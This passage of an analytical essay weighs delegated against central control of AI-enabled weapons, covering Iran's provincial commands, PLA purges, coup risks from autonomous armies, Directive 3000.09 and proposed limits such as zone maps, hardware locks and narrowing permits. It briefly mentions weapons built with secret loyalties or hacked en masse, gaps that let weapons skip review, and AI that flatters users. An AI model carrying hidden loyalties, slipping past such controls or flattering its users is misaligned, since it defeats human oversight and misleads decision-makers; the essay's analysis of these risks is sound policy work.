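4. Therefore the risk of unauthorised or escalating force rises.

### How well the argument holds

AI helps a small unit find more targets. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) reports that Maven cut the time needed to turn satellite images into strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. But a platoon with ten small drones can do only ten drones' worth of damage, however good its software. Escalation also depends more on which targets a unit hits than on how many, since one missile fired across the wrong border can escalate a conflict more than a hundred fired at the front. AI therefore adds most to the danger from units that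 already had long-range weapons but could not find targets for them.

Delegation gives a unit effective control only if the unit has everything it needs to fire, as the crew near Tehran did. Split control can deny a unit that control, for example by requiring a code from higher command. Ukraine's drone units fall in between. The defence ministry can stop paying for their drones and a supplier can stop updating the software, but neither step would prevent an immediate attack.

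Whether superiors can see and correct a unit depends largely on the radio link. When it works, they may intervene too much. Salvatore Corrado, a U.S. officer whose 2025 thesis is summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, describes senior leaders who watch live data and step in when a junior commander departs slightly from what they expected. The argument that local discretion is the greater danger is stronger when jamming cuts the link, because a full record of the strike, read the next morning, comes too late to prevent a first bad attack, though it may prevent a second.

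The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that superiors judge better than the unit does. That was true in Cuba in 1962, because Moscow knew how the negotiations stood, but in Minab the mistake was in the central database.

Even so, the number of unauthorised attacks can rise while each attack becomes less likely to be unauthorised. Suppose a unit used to make ten attacks a month, and one in 100 was unauthorised. With AI it makes 60 a month, and software checks cut the rate to one in 200. The expected number of unauthorised attacks triples, from 0.1 to 0.3 a month.

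### The cost of waiting for permission

Defenders of mission command reply that an army that waits for permission will lose to one that doesn't. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* notes that Prussian generals gave their subordinates freedom because long distances and faster movement had made it impossible to direct a whole battle from one place. It also notes that Ukrainian and foreign observers credited mission command for Ukraine's tactical superiority over Russia's more rigid forces early in the war. This is some evidence for mission command, but Ukraine's soldiers were also defending their own country, so it is hard to isolate the effect of their command style. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) also advises the American military to look for uses of AI that take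 advantage of mission command.

Cui (2025), a Chinese writer on naval tactics, disagrees, at least about war at sea. The U.S. Naval War College translated his essay, *Mission Command Is Not The Antidote*, from the magazine Modern Ships. He accepts that front-line units often understand their own area better than headquarters does, but denies that delegation can make up for broken communications in the western Pacific. The translators' summary gives three of his reasons: an American carrier group already has a flat command structure, the U.S. Navy has few ships in reserve, and a warship's commander would have to agree with the president or defence secretary about which targets achieve strategic effects, which Cui thinks is impossible.

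His last reason is the strongest. A captain who cannot reach Washington may know exactly where an enemy ship is but not whether sinking it would widen the war. This reason applies much less to a platoon choosing between two tanks.

### Iran's 31 provincial commands

Central control also fails if an enemy destroys the headquarters. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards.

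Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led Iran's Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, had divided their command into 31 cells, one for each province, so that each could fight on if the others were lost, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026). On 1 March Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that military units were isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. The units fired missiles and drones across the Middle East for days.

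This is ambiguous evidence that pre-delegation worked. In RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, the military analyst Sascha Bruchmann took the barrages as a sign that Iran's command system was still working. If he was right, they are weaker evidence of how well isolated provinces fight alone. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, a think tank, expected dispersed units to be harder to destroy but less effective, because they could not mass their fire. He thought disciplined units would keep fighting while less experienced ones fell into confusion.

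The risks of dispersal appeared within a week. Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces issued unusually direct denials of both. Turkish officials would have struggled to tell whether a provincial commander had decided to fire, the missile had strayed off course, or Tehran had ordered the launch and later disowned it.

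Araghchi also said that the system let Iran decide when and how the war would end. That is doubtful for any unit that has lost touch with Tehran, because an order to stop also needs a working link. *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) reported in July that Iran's diplomatic and military actions were at odds, which raised questions about who was directing its response. In always/never terms, Iran had made sure that its forces could always fire, but this weakened its control over when they did.

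### Software as a tighter leash

AI may instead strengthen central control. A drone can transmit its position, its video and every command it receives without anyone writing a report. Its software can also keep the warhead unarmed within 200 metres of any house on the map, a limit that a frightened crew might ignore. With such weapons and a working link, superiors could see much more of what local units do, and correct mistakes sooner, than the argument against those units assumes.

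The limits work only if the data behind them is accurate. If a family has moved into a barn that the map doesn't show as a house, the drone will attack the barn while staying within its limits. *The PLA and Mission Command*, a paper on the Chinese military, warns that dependence on central orders and automated decisions also makes a force vulnerable to enemy interference and cyberattack.

Closer supervision can also weaken subordinates. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that a commander who can reach almost every unit will stop coaching subordinates and start moving them like chess pieces. They add that political leaders who can see the battlefield this closely may bypass their staff's advice, and may even find preventive war more tempting. The French Army has found that some centralising digital tools slow down or discourage subordinates.

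An American officer, Robert Bateman, gave a similar warning in 1996, predicting that mission command would end with the last company commander who had fought without digital systems. Western armies still teach mission command thirty years later, so better networks evidently do not end it by themselves.

### What Chinese officers write about trust

In China the question of trust is openly political, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Communist Party. Political officers share responsibility with commanders, and the system extends down to companies, according to the U.S. Army paper *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (T2COM, 2025). *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (Military Times, 2025) notes that they serve even on submarines on patrol. Chinese doctrine prescribes a form of mission command, but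 *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* (Wirth, 2025) finds that President Xi Jinping has gone against it by concentrating decisions in his own hands.

Some PLA researchers want to give junior commanders more authority because they expect new technology and large amounts of data to overload decision-makers. In a summary of their report *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) draw three possible futures from Chinese military writings. In one, Beijing fully trusts its officers and the PLA becomes faster and harder to paralyse, which might embolden its leaders to use force. In another, Beijing keeps central control and decisions stay slow.

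In the remaining future, senior leaders endorse delegation but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. Some units then exceed their authority, while others receive orders directly from generals who skip the levels of command in between. This partial reform may be the most dangerous of the three futures in a crisis, because neither Beijing nor its opponents could be sure who had decided on an attack. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues also warn that micromanagement may leave front-line units with "autonomy in name only". This is the reverse of de facto autonomy, because the unit has formal authority over a decision that its superiors still make.

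AI could let Beijing rely less on officers it distrusts. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, writes that the PLA sees AI, especially in command decisions, as a chance to challenge the military dominance of the United States and NATO. In public, though, articles in the PLA's own newspaper say that people keep the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and found that the number stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That was only slightly faster than the growth in articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same years. The newspaper's writers usually argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

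Xi has meanwhile removed many of the people who were supposed to bear it. After investigations announced in January 2026, the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had only two of its seven members left, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim suspects that Xi hopes AI will compensate for the officers he has purged.

Lim doubts that it can. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software that uses their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Targeting software that works from sensor images is much less exposed to this problem. PLA Daily writers discuss both faulty AI data and false reporting, but Lim found no article connecting the purges to the data that military AI would use. He acknowledges that the newspaper may be unable to print one.

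In June 2026, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that a PLA Daily article had warned that AI may flatter its users and confirm choices they have already made. A feared leader who receives more data will therefore not necessarily get a more accurate picture.

### Armies built to protect their rulers

Purges are one form of coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to keep an army from seizing power. A RAND (2025) study of China's military lists others: promoting officers for loyalty instead of merit, fragmenting the command structure, and running everything through a highly centralised network. It finds that the more a military concentrates on coup-proofing, the worse it tends to perform in battle.

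Coup-proofing can weaken an army because a general chosen for loyalty may be a poor commander. Division commanders who are kept apart so that they can't plot together will also struggle to plan an attack together, and a brigade that needs the capital's permission to move will often move too late. But coup-proofing may not cause all of the weakness, since insecure governments may have bad armies for other reasons too.

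Rulers have had to choose between an army that fights well and one that cannot threaten them. Weapons that reliably obeyed one person would remove the need to choose.

### Soldiers who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines this danger, starting from the fact that even a dictator depends on other people. Someone planning a coup has to persuade soldiers to take part, and in established democracies soldiers rarely agree, partly because they expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution. Fully autonomous weapons could make their cooperation unnecessary. The whole army would not have to be automated, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

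AI-enabled weapons could be used in a coup even if nobody intended one when buying them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a rival power rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never specify which takes priority. The robots may therefore follow some of his illegal orders, including orders that help him stage a coup. In other scenarios, a developer builds a secret loyalty into the software, or someone hacks many weapons at once.

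Forethought is writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts and machines that can replace soldiers entirely, which today's attack drones do not do. But the check that human subordinates provide can weaken long before such systems exist. In a 2024 thesis, also summarised by Air University, Dash Dalrymple argues that handing decisions to AI removes subordinates who could refuse an unethical order. Some pilots did refuse doubtful orders from Talon Anvil.

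Soldiers are not a dependable safeguard either. By Forethought's count, people carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A machine trained to reject illegal orders might in principle do better than a frightened conscript. Forethought recommends such training, but concedes that it is unclear what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when rival authorities disagree about what is legal. Generals might also resist buying weapons that can refuse their orders in battle.

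### Two ways to spread control

Forethought's other main remedy is to ensure that no single person commands enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and it offers two designs. In one, the army keeps its normal hierarchy and each junior officer commands a small group of weapons, so a general can use a large force only by going through many human subordinates. In the other, a large group of weapons acts together, but only on orders that several people have approved. Bigger changes of objective could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

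Giving small groups of weapons to junior officers makes a coup harder, but it brings back the first danger raised about local units, that a single officer could order an attack across a border. Suppose an army has 10,000 autonomous weapons and a coup would take 2,000 of them. If 100 officers command 100 weapons each, the plotters need 20 officers. If 1,000 officers command ten each, they need 200, which is much harder to arrange in secret. But the second arrangement also has ten times as many officers who could order a cross-border attack, though each has fewer weapons.

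Requiring several approvals, as with nuclear keys, makes misuse harder, but each additional approval also makes a timely response less likely. The approvers need working communication links with one another, and if the president appoints all of them, they may all approve whatever the president wants. Loyal appointments can also undermine the small-group design, because a leader who promotes only loyal lieutenants can regain personal control of the army platoon by platoon.

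Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that works independently of the weapon's AI. It could stop machines that had joined a coup, unless jamming blocked the signal. But an enemy who obtained the switch could disarm the army, and a president who had sole control of it could disable the units defending parliament.

An army could combine delegated and split control. Junior officers might control small groups for defending an assigned area, while any large movement, or any deployment in the country's own cities, would need many approvals. More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens at all. This rule would barely limit an army in a foreign war, and it would protect against the most obvious use of such weapons in a coup.

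### When each side has the better case

A rough calculation brings the competing risks together. Suppose that under central control a necessary response fails with probability *f*, at a cost *L*, and headquarters orders a wrong attack with probability *c*, at a cost *H*. Under local control the response always comes, but the unit makes a wrong attack with probability *w*, also at a cost *H*. Local control then does less expected harm if

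*f* × *L* > (*w* − *c*) × *H*.

With invented values of 0.2 for *f*, 10 for *L*, 0.02 for *w*, 0.01 for *c* and 50 for *H*, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.5, so the commander should delegate. If the harm from a wrong attack, *H*, is instead 1,000 because the target lies across the border of a nuclear power, the right side rises to 10 and the decision should stay at headquarters.

Acts that can be undone have a low *H*. A unit that jams a drone by mistake can switch the jammer off, so there is little reason to make it ask first, but a missile launch deserves more caution.

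Poor communication links raise *f* and so favour delegation, but they also make it harder to recall a weapon, which raises *H*. A battery under attack should usually be able to defend itself when the radio fails, but a failed radio is also a reason not to launch a long-range drone that can be used safely only if someone can recall it.

The need for speed favours local control only if the threat itself is fast. An incoming cruise missile leaves no time to consult anyone, but a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years can wait while someone looks at a recent photograph, even if the commander is in a hurry.

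Delegation is safer in a disciplined force than in a militia because well-trained officers lower *w*. But if leaders are more likely than their officers to order a wrongful attack, *c* exceeds *w* and the formula favours local control at any speed. The formula also understates the danger from such leaders, because it treats both kinds of wrongful attack as equally harmful, even though a lieutenant can misuse a few drones while a president with an automated army could turn it on the whole country.

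Local misuse of today's military drones is probably more frequent than central misuse, but usually less dangerous. The danger from central control grows as machines replace soldiers who might refuse orders. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recommends moving control up and down the hierarchy as an operation unfolds, for instance by centralising it for a complicated joint attack and then handing it back. This is useful in battle, but a leader planning a coup could use the same power to take control of every unit at once, so someone else would need the power to block the change.

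## Limits set before and during use

An army can limit an AI-enabled weapon before anyone uses it, such as by refusing to buy it or approving it only against certain targets. It can also build in limits that apply during an attack, such as a boundary on a map or a lock that prevents firing until somebody approves the shot. Limits set in advance depend on a forecast of how troops will use the weapon. Those that apply during use can respond to events, but many need a working radio link.

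All of them are hard to apply when a unit loses its link while under attack. Suppose that at two in the morning three enemy armoured vehicles reach the east bank of the river, opposite one of the brigade's platoons. The platoon has six attack drones in the air, with software that can search for vehicles on its own. Jamming has cut the pilots' links to the drones and the platoon's radio link to brigade, where the duty officer holds engagement authority. A family lives in a farmhouse 300 metres from the vehicles and keeps a tractor in the yard. The vehicles may overrun the platoon unless the drones attack, but if the drones attack on their own they may hit the tractor.

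### Weapon legal reviews

Many states must check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon before they adopt it. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out similar reviews under its own policy. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers check the weapon against all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

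A review of the platoon's drones might find that their software distinguishes tanks from tractors well in open country but poorly in a farmyard. The lawyers could then approve the drones for open country only. If they found that nobody could aim the drones lawfully anywhere, no unit would receive them or have the chance to misuse them.

A legal review does much less to determine who decides on an attack. The lawyers examine the weapon and its intended use, and may assume that a pilot picks each target. If pilots get into the habit of letting the software pick, nothing prompts a new review, because the weapon itself hasn't changed.

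Software updates cause a similar difficulty. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, which sets the ten-day target for legal reviews, also tells the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the department's announcement. This avoids pointless repeat reviews of a net launcher. But when engineers retrain a recognition model every night, someone has to judge whether each change is material, and they can't tell by looking at the drone.

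### The senior review in Directive 3000.09

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

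Before fielding, these officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement and that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does not behave as intended. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, calls the review a simple checklist based on existing rules. He stresses that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or regulate research and prototyping. However, a prototype that troops use in real operations counts as fielded, so a drone used this way must pass the second review even if it is labelled experimental.

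The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant for autonomous use;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does.

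The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980, is exempt as a defensive weapon. Horowitz explains that an operator normally controls it but can switch it to automatic when too many missiles arrive for a person to track.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. But the directive sets no expiry date for the waiver, so a weapon rushed into service for one war could still be used in later wars without the senior review.

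The review makes it harder for a machine to gain the power to choose targets without a senior official's approval. In the river example, a single setting made a semi-autonomous drone autonomous. Regional commanders need the same senior approval to modify a weapon in this way or to use it outside the exemptions.

The review requirement has gaps. The service that wants a weapon first judges whether the weapon needs the review, and a working group of Pentagon officials advises only if asked. A drone that could find and attack targets on its own can skip the review if the service doesn't intend to use it that way.

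A weapon that has passed review needs a new one only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Small updates can add up. If each nightly update changed the label on a different 1 per cent of vehicles, 30 per cent of the labels would have changed after a month, though no single update looked substantial. The directive requires the services to watch for changes that call for new tests, but some officials in GAO's survey of ten AI projects did not know whether anyone would watch for them. According to KJZZ, four of the ten also said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, which are only a memo and carry less weight than a directive.

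Targeting software that is separate from any weapon also appears to escape the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. This would bring programs like Maven closer to the review, which makes sense if a person who has only seconds to check each target mostly accepts what the program proposes. The definition would need care, though, because even a program that only stores satellite images contributes to strikes.

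Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review works. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews months after the new version of the directive took effect, and the Pentagon has disclosed little since. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

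### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The White House wants the update to ensure that the AI systems it adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and wants a further review every year.

As of early December, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have updated it without releasing the new text, as it did with the targeting doctrine it revised in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

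NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sums this up as no "kill switches" in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). The rule would stop a company from switching off drones during a dispute, but a supplier would still have influence if the government approved its nightly updates without understanding them.

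In the same piece, Horowitz welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on responsible commanders, which he considers closer to President Biden's policy than the White House admits. He expected the update and thought a clearer text would help, but warned that its value would depend on what it said and whether officials followed it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, worried about the short deadline. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allies and civilians from weaker safeguards. He feared that an enemy might trigger a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, and that the host country might then close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June but had received none a week after writing, according to NOTUS's *The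 U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any such policy may be out of date within six months, which favours the yearly reviews.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop. But Horowitz had pointed out a year earlier that the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive and that its drafters left it out on purpose. If officials describe the current rule this loosely, their reassurances about the next one are worth little until the text is public.

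Congress could make parts of the directive law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require weapons that people can supervise, stop and return to manual control. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the weapons work against an adapting enemy, although the department's budget request cuts the office's funds by two-thirds. NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what human judgement would look like. The bill describes what the weapon must allow a person to do, but not how much that person must know or consider.

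Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final version in November, so these requirements were not yet law.

### Deveraux's rules for each level of command

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, Deveraux (2026) counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in the directive. The standards of America's allies are hardly more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

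Brennan Deveraux argues that people exercise judgement long before the last seconds of an attack, when they design a weapon, choose its mission and decide where to send it. He wants the Pentagon to write down what each level of command must do before launch. Operators would need special training and certification. Who holds release authority, the right to launch the weapon, would depend on the weapon and the theatre. A division or joint task force might hold it for drones that hunt deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could hold it for less controversial ones. Staffs would work through a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Commanders would have to report and investigate attacks that go wrong.

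His scheme reduces a unit's temptation to act without authority when the officer who holds it is too far away. He warns against reserving release authority for the defence secretary or a regional commander, since that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon and limit its use. He models his levels on existing rules for long-range missiles and scatterable mines, so an army could adopt them without new technology.

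The weakness of his proposal is that a lawful planning process by a trained staff would satisfy its requirement for human judgement. If the staff accept a program's targets in twenty seconds each, the paperwork may look the same as if they had discussed them for an hour. He also argues that people always control these weapons because they design and task them. They do control the weapon's general behaviour this way, but an engineer who set a confidence threshold two years ago did not decide to attack a particular tractor.

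### One sortie through three areas

In his Lieber Institute essay, Carey proposes limiting what a drone may do depending on the place and time. Testers would give the drone a certified rating for each kind of task. Commanders would divide the battlefield into areas, which he calls cells, and set a maximum level of autonomy for each according to the risk there. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change its behaviour without receiving a message.

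He mentions a drone that crosses a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory in one flight. Suppose it takes off at 02:00 and flies east at 100 kilometres an hour, under these invented limits:

| Area | Distance from launch | What the drone may attack | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabited village | 0 to 5 km | Nothing | All night |
| Friendly platoon | 5 to 10 km | Only a target a pilot marks | All night |
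| Empty enemy ground | Beyond 10 km | Tracked vehicles it finds by itself | 02:05 to 02:25 |

The drone leaves the village at 02:03. A minute later, jamming cuts the link while the drone is above the platoon. Nobody can now mark a target, so the drone cannot attack there. At 02:06 it crosses into the enemy area and may start choosing targets. That permission ends at 02:25 and the drone drops to its most restrictive mode, so it must ignore a tank it finds at 02:26.

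The drone has to know where it is. If jamming blocks satellite navigation from take-off and its position error grows by 20 metres a minute, the error reaches 300 metres at 02:15. If 300 metres is the largest safe error for the enemy area, perhaps because there are houses just beyond it, the last ten minutes of the permission are unsafe. Carey would not certify a drone for autonomous attacks in an area where its error could exceed the limit.

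The map prevents a drone that loses contact from choosing targets without authorisation. Within an open area, the commander has delegated that choice to the drone, and the record shows who authorised this, within what limits and until when. That record is more informative than a signature for each of a thousand targets that nobody had time to examine.

But drawing the map can become the same kind of chore. Suppose a brigade divides an area of 10 by 30 kilometres into cells 500 metres square and renews each one every two hours. Its 1,200 cells would require 14,400 decisions a day, leaving the ten reviewers in the invented headquarters 20 seconds for each. Cells two kilometres square would reduce this to 900 decisions a day, with over five minutes for each. But then a single farmhouse would either close four square kilometres to autonomous attack or be overlooked in a cell where such attacks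 are allowed.

Carey answers that commanders can choose a cell size that people can review, and that AI could draft the map for their approval. Even if the draft is good, the commander would again be approving a machine's proposal. An outdated record on this map would also do as much damage as the false label on a target list did in Minab. Carey concedes that the main difficulty is keeping the map accurate as a battle moves, and that certified ratings do not guarantee safety.

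Armies already use parts of this scheme. They draw no-fire areas, and they open and close "kill boxes", map areas in which forces may attack under agreed conditions. Carey's proposal is new in tying a machine's autonomy to the area and to a certified rating.

### A lock outside the AI

A map does not help if an enemy can make the software ignore it. In his Modern War Institute essay, Oktenli therefore wants a separate mechanism, preferably secured by hardware that the AI can't alter, to determine whether the weapon may act. It would work somewhat like the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, but it would check each dangerous action instead of only arming the weapon once.

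Suppose one of the platoon's drones finds a vehicle and its AI proposes an attack. The lock compares the proposal with the permissions the commander has set. If the action is minor and reversible, such as taking another picture, the drone may go ahead at once. If the attack could do irreversible harm, the lock holds the drone for a limited time, perhaps 20 seconds, and requests a person's approval. The drone attacks if approval arrives within that time. Otherwise it breaks off, even if approval arrives later.

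Requiring human approval to fire keeps a machine from finishing an attack before its supervisor can react. This requirement might have prevented the Patriot launch that killed an American pilot in April 2003, because an order to make the launchers ready would not have counted as permission to fire. It would also interrupt a series of harmless-looking steps before it ended in an attack, because a machine might need no approval to follow a group of soldiers but would need it to shoot at them.

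The lock needs information about what the drone is about to attack, and much of that may come from the AI it is supposed to check. If the AI labels a bus as a tank, the lock treats the request as an attack on a tank. Oktenli would pass the decision to a person when trust in the sensor data falls or the machine's action doesn't fit its own assessment. That helps when the label is doubtful, but not when the AI is wrong with high confidence. The lock also doesn't stop a tired operator from approving everything.

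Whoever controls the lock controls the weapon, and under NSPM-11 a company could not keep the power to withhold permission. The armed forces would therefore have to hold the codes and replace any that an enemy stole. Oktenli describes properties that a program office could require and testers could check on a range, not a weapon already fitted with such a lock.

### Credentials that narrow on the way down

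The Australian "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" would require each delegation to carry a credential, which is a digital permit that a weapon can check. Each credential would have to be narrower than the one above it.

In the river example, the division's permit might cover military vehicles east of the river for 24 hours. The brigade could pass on the northern half of that area until dawn. The battalion could pass on tracked vehicles in one square of the map for two hours, and the drone's own permit might last 20 minutes. If each permit is a set of allowed attacks, each set must lie inside the one before it:

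drone ⊆ battalion ⊆ brigade ⊆ division.

If a battalion tried to give its drones a target west of the river, the permit would be invalid and the drones would not act on it. This prevents a unit, or a technician with the password, from quietly widening its own authority. Such limits could also have made it harder for Talon Anvil to apply the self-defence label too broadly. If self-defence permits had covered only targets within two kilometres of friendly troops, relabelling a distant strike as self-defence would not have produced a valid permit.

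A rule that each permit can allow no more than the one above it does not help if the top permit is too broad. If the division allows attacks on "any vehicle", every permit below it may do so too. The rule binds only weapons that check for permits, so a unit could avoid it by building its own drones. It also does not prevent a drone from mistaking a tractor for a tracked vehicle.

A drone that carries the whole chain can check a permit without a link, but headquarters can't withdraw a permit from a drone it can't reach. Permits can have short expiry times instead, but these become a burden in a long fight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 27-hour fight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, from his time in a Ranger platoon. A drone would have needed 81 permits of 20 minutes each to cover it.

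### A minimum of five seconds

Another proposal would set a minimum decision time of five seconds. In its simplest form, the approval button would stay inactive for that long after a target appeared on the screen, so that an operator could not click by reflex or approve a whole queue with one keystroke.

A five-second minimum review for each target would barely affect the headquarters that get the most criticism. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender spent four times that minimum. Ten reviewers working a combined 80 hours a day could approve 57,600 targets a day and still meet it.

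In close defence the same delay can be dangerous. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 139 metres in five seconds. If a crew first sees it 500 metres away, they lose more than a quarter of their time to shoot it down. A longer minimum delay for buildings and none for incoming drones would make more sense than the same minimum for every target. Even then, a timer doesn't show whether the person is studying the picture or waiting for the button to light up.

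### The platoon without a link

The mechanisms lead to different results for the platoon by the river.

| Mechanism | What the six drones may do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Attack only in settings the lawyers approved | In force |
| Directive 3000.09 | Finish an attack within their limits; otherwise stop or ask an operator | In force; no public update |
| Deveraux's rules | Attack if the right headquarters approved such a mission before launch | Proposal |
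| Carey's map | Attack in open areas until the time runs out | Proposal, though armies already use maps to limit fire |
| Oktenli's lock | Hold, then break off if no approval arrives | Proposal |
| Narrowing credentials | Attack within the last permit until it expires | Proposal |
| Five-second minimum | No effect, because no request reaches a screen | Proposal |

The directive does not require a weapon to stop just because it loses its communications link. Horowitz gives the example of a missile that finds its own target after launch and that nobody can overrule. He considers the human judgement sufficient because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile. A drone must break off or request help only when it can't finish the attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. Deveraux reads this as requiring a drone to return to base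 or self-destruct if it needs new instructions and can't get them, which he calls an extra burden for units that fight without reliable communications.

It is doubtful that the platoon's drones are exempt from the senior review as defensive weapons, even if a trench counts as an occupied base. The exemption covers only supervised weapons, whose operators can intervene even after a failure, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure. A drone that its operator can stop only by radio does not clearly meet that definition.

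### When stopping costs lives

One objection to stopping by default is that the platoon may die while its drones circle overhead. Another is that if a jammer stops every drone in the valley, an attacking force will bring jammers. In terms of the earlier comparison between local and central control, jamming raises the chance that a necessary response fails from perhaps 20 per cent to nearly 100. Even the directive accepts some risk of error, since its definition of minimising failures rules out making a weapon safe by never letting it engage a target.

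Oktenli replies that an army will not trust fast weapons at the front unless it can limit them, and that his lock would stop only actions with serious consequences. This addresses the complaint that safeguards slow everything down, but it is less satisfying for the platoon, because he sets the level of authority by what the weapon might hit. Holding fire can also have irreversible consequences, which the lock would need to take into account.

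Stopping by default can also save soldiers. A drone searching for targets on its own in the dark may attack one of the brigade's own vehicles coming to help, and friendly fire was among Gallego's main worries. The platoon would still have its other weapons, and American rules would allow it to use them in self-defence. A pilot could also still control a drone connected by fibre-optic cable.

The better reply is that a commander can decide before the attack what the drones will do if the link fails. The battalion could allow them to attack tracked vehicles autonomously in the strip of ground in front of the trenches, but not in the farmyard. It could also let the platoon commander renew that permission, but not widen it, by plugging a cable into each drone before launch. Oktenli's lock could accept such a permission in place of a live approval if the brigade had agreed beforehand. The drones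 would then attack the three vehicles under delegated control, and break off if the vehicles moved into the yard.

This works only if someone thought about the strip of ground before the jamming began, and it gives the enemy a reason to drive through the farmyard. Limiting the types of target also involves a trade-off. Deveraux notes that a ban on attacking wheeled vehicles would avoid confusion with civilian ones. The ban would protect the family if they fled across the open strip by tractor, as long as the software recognised its wheels, but it would also let through the trucks carrying enemy infantry.

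## Who answers afterwards

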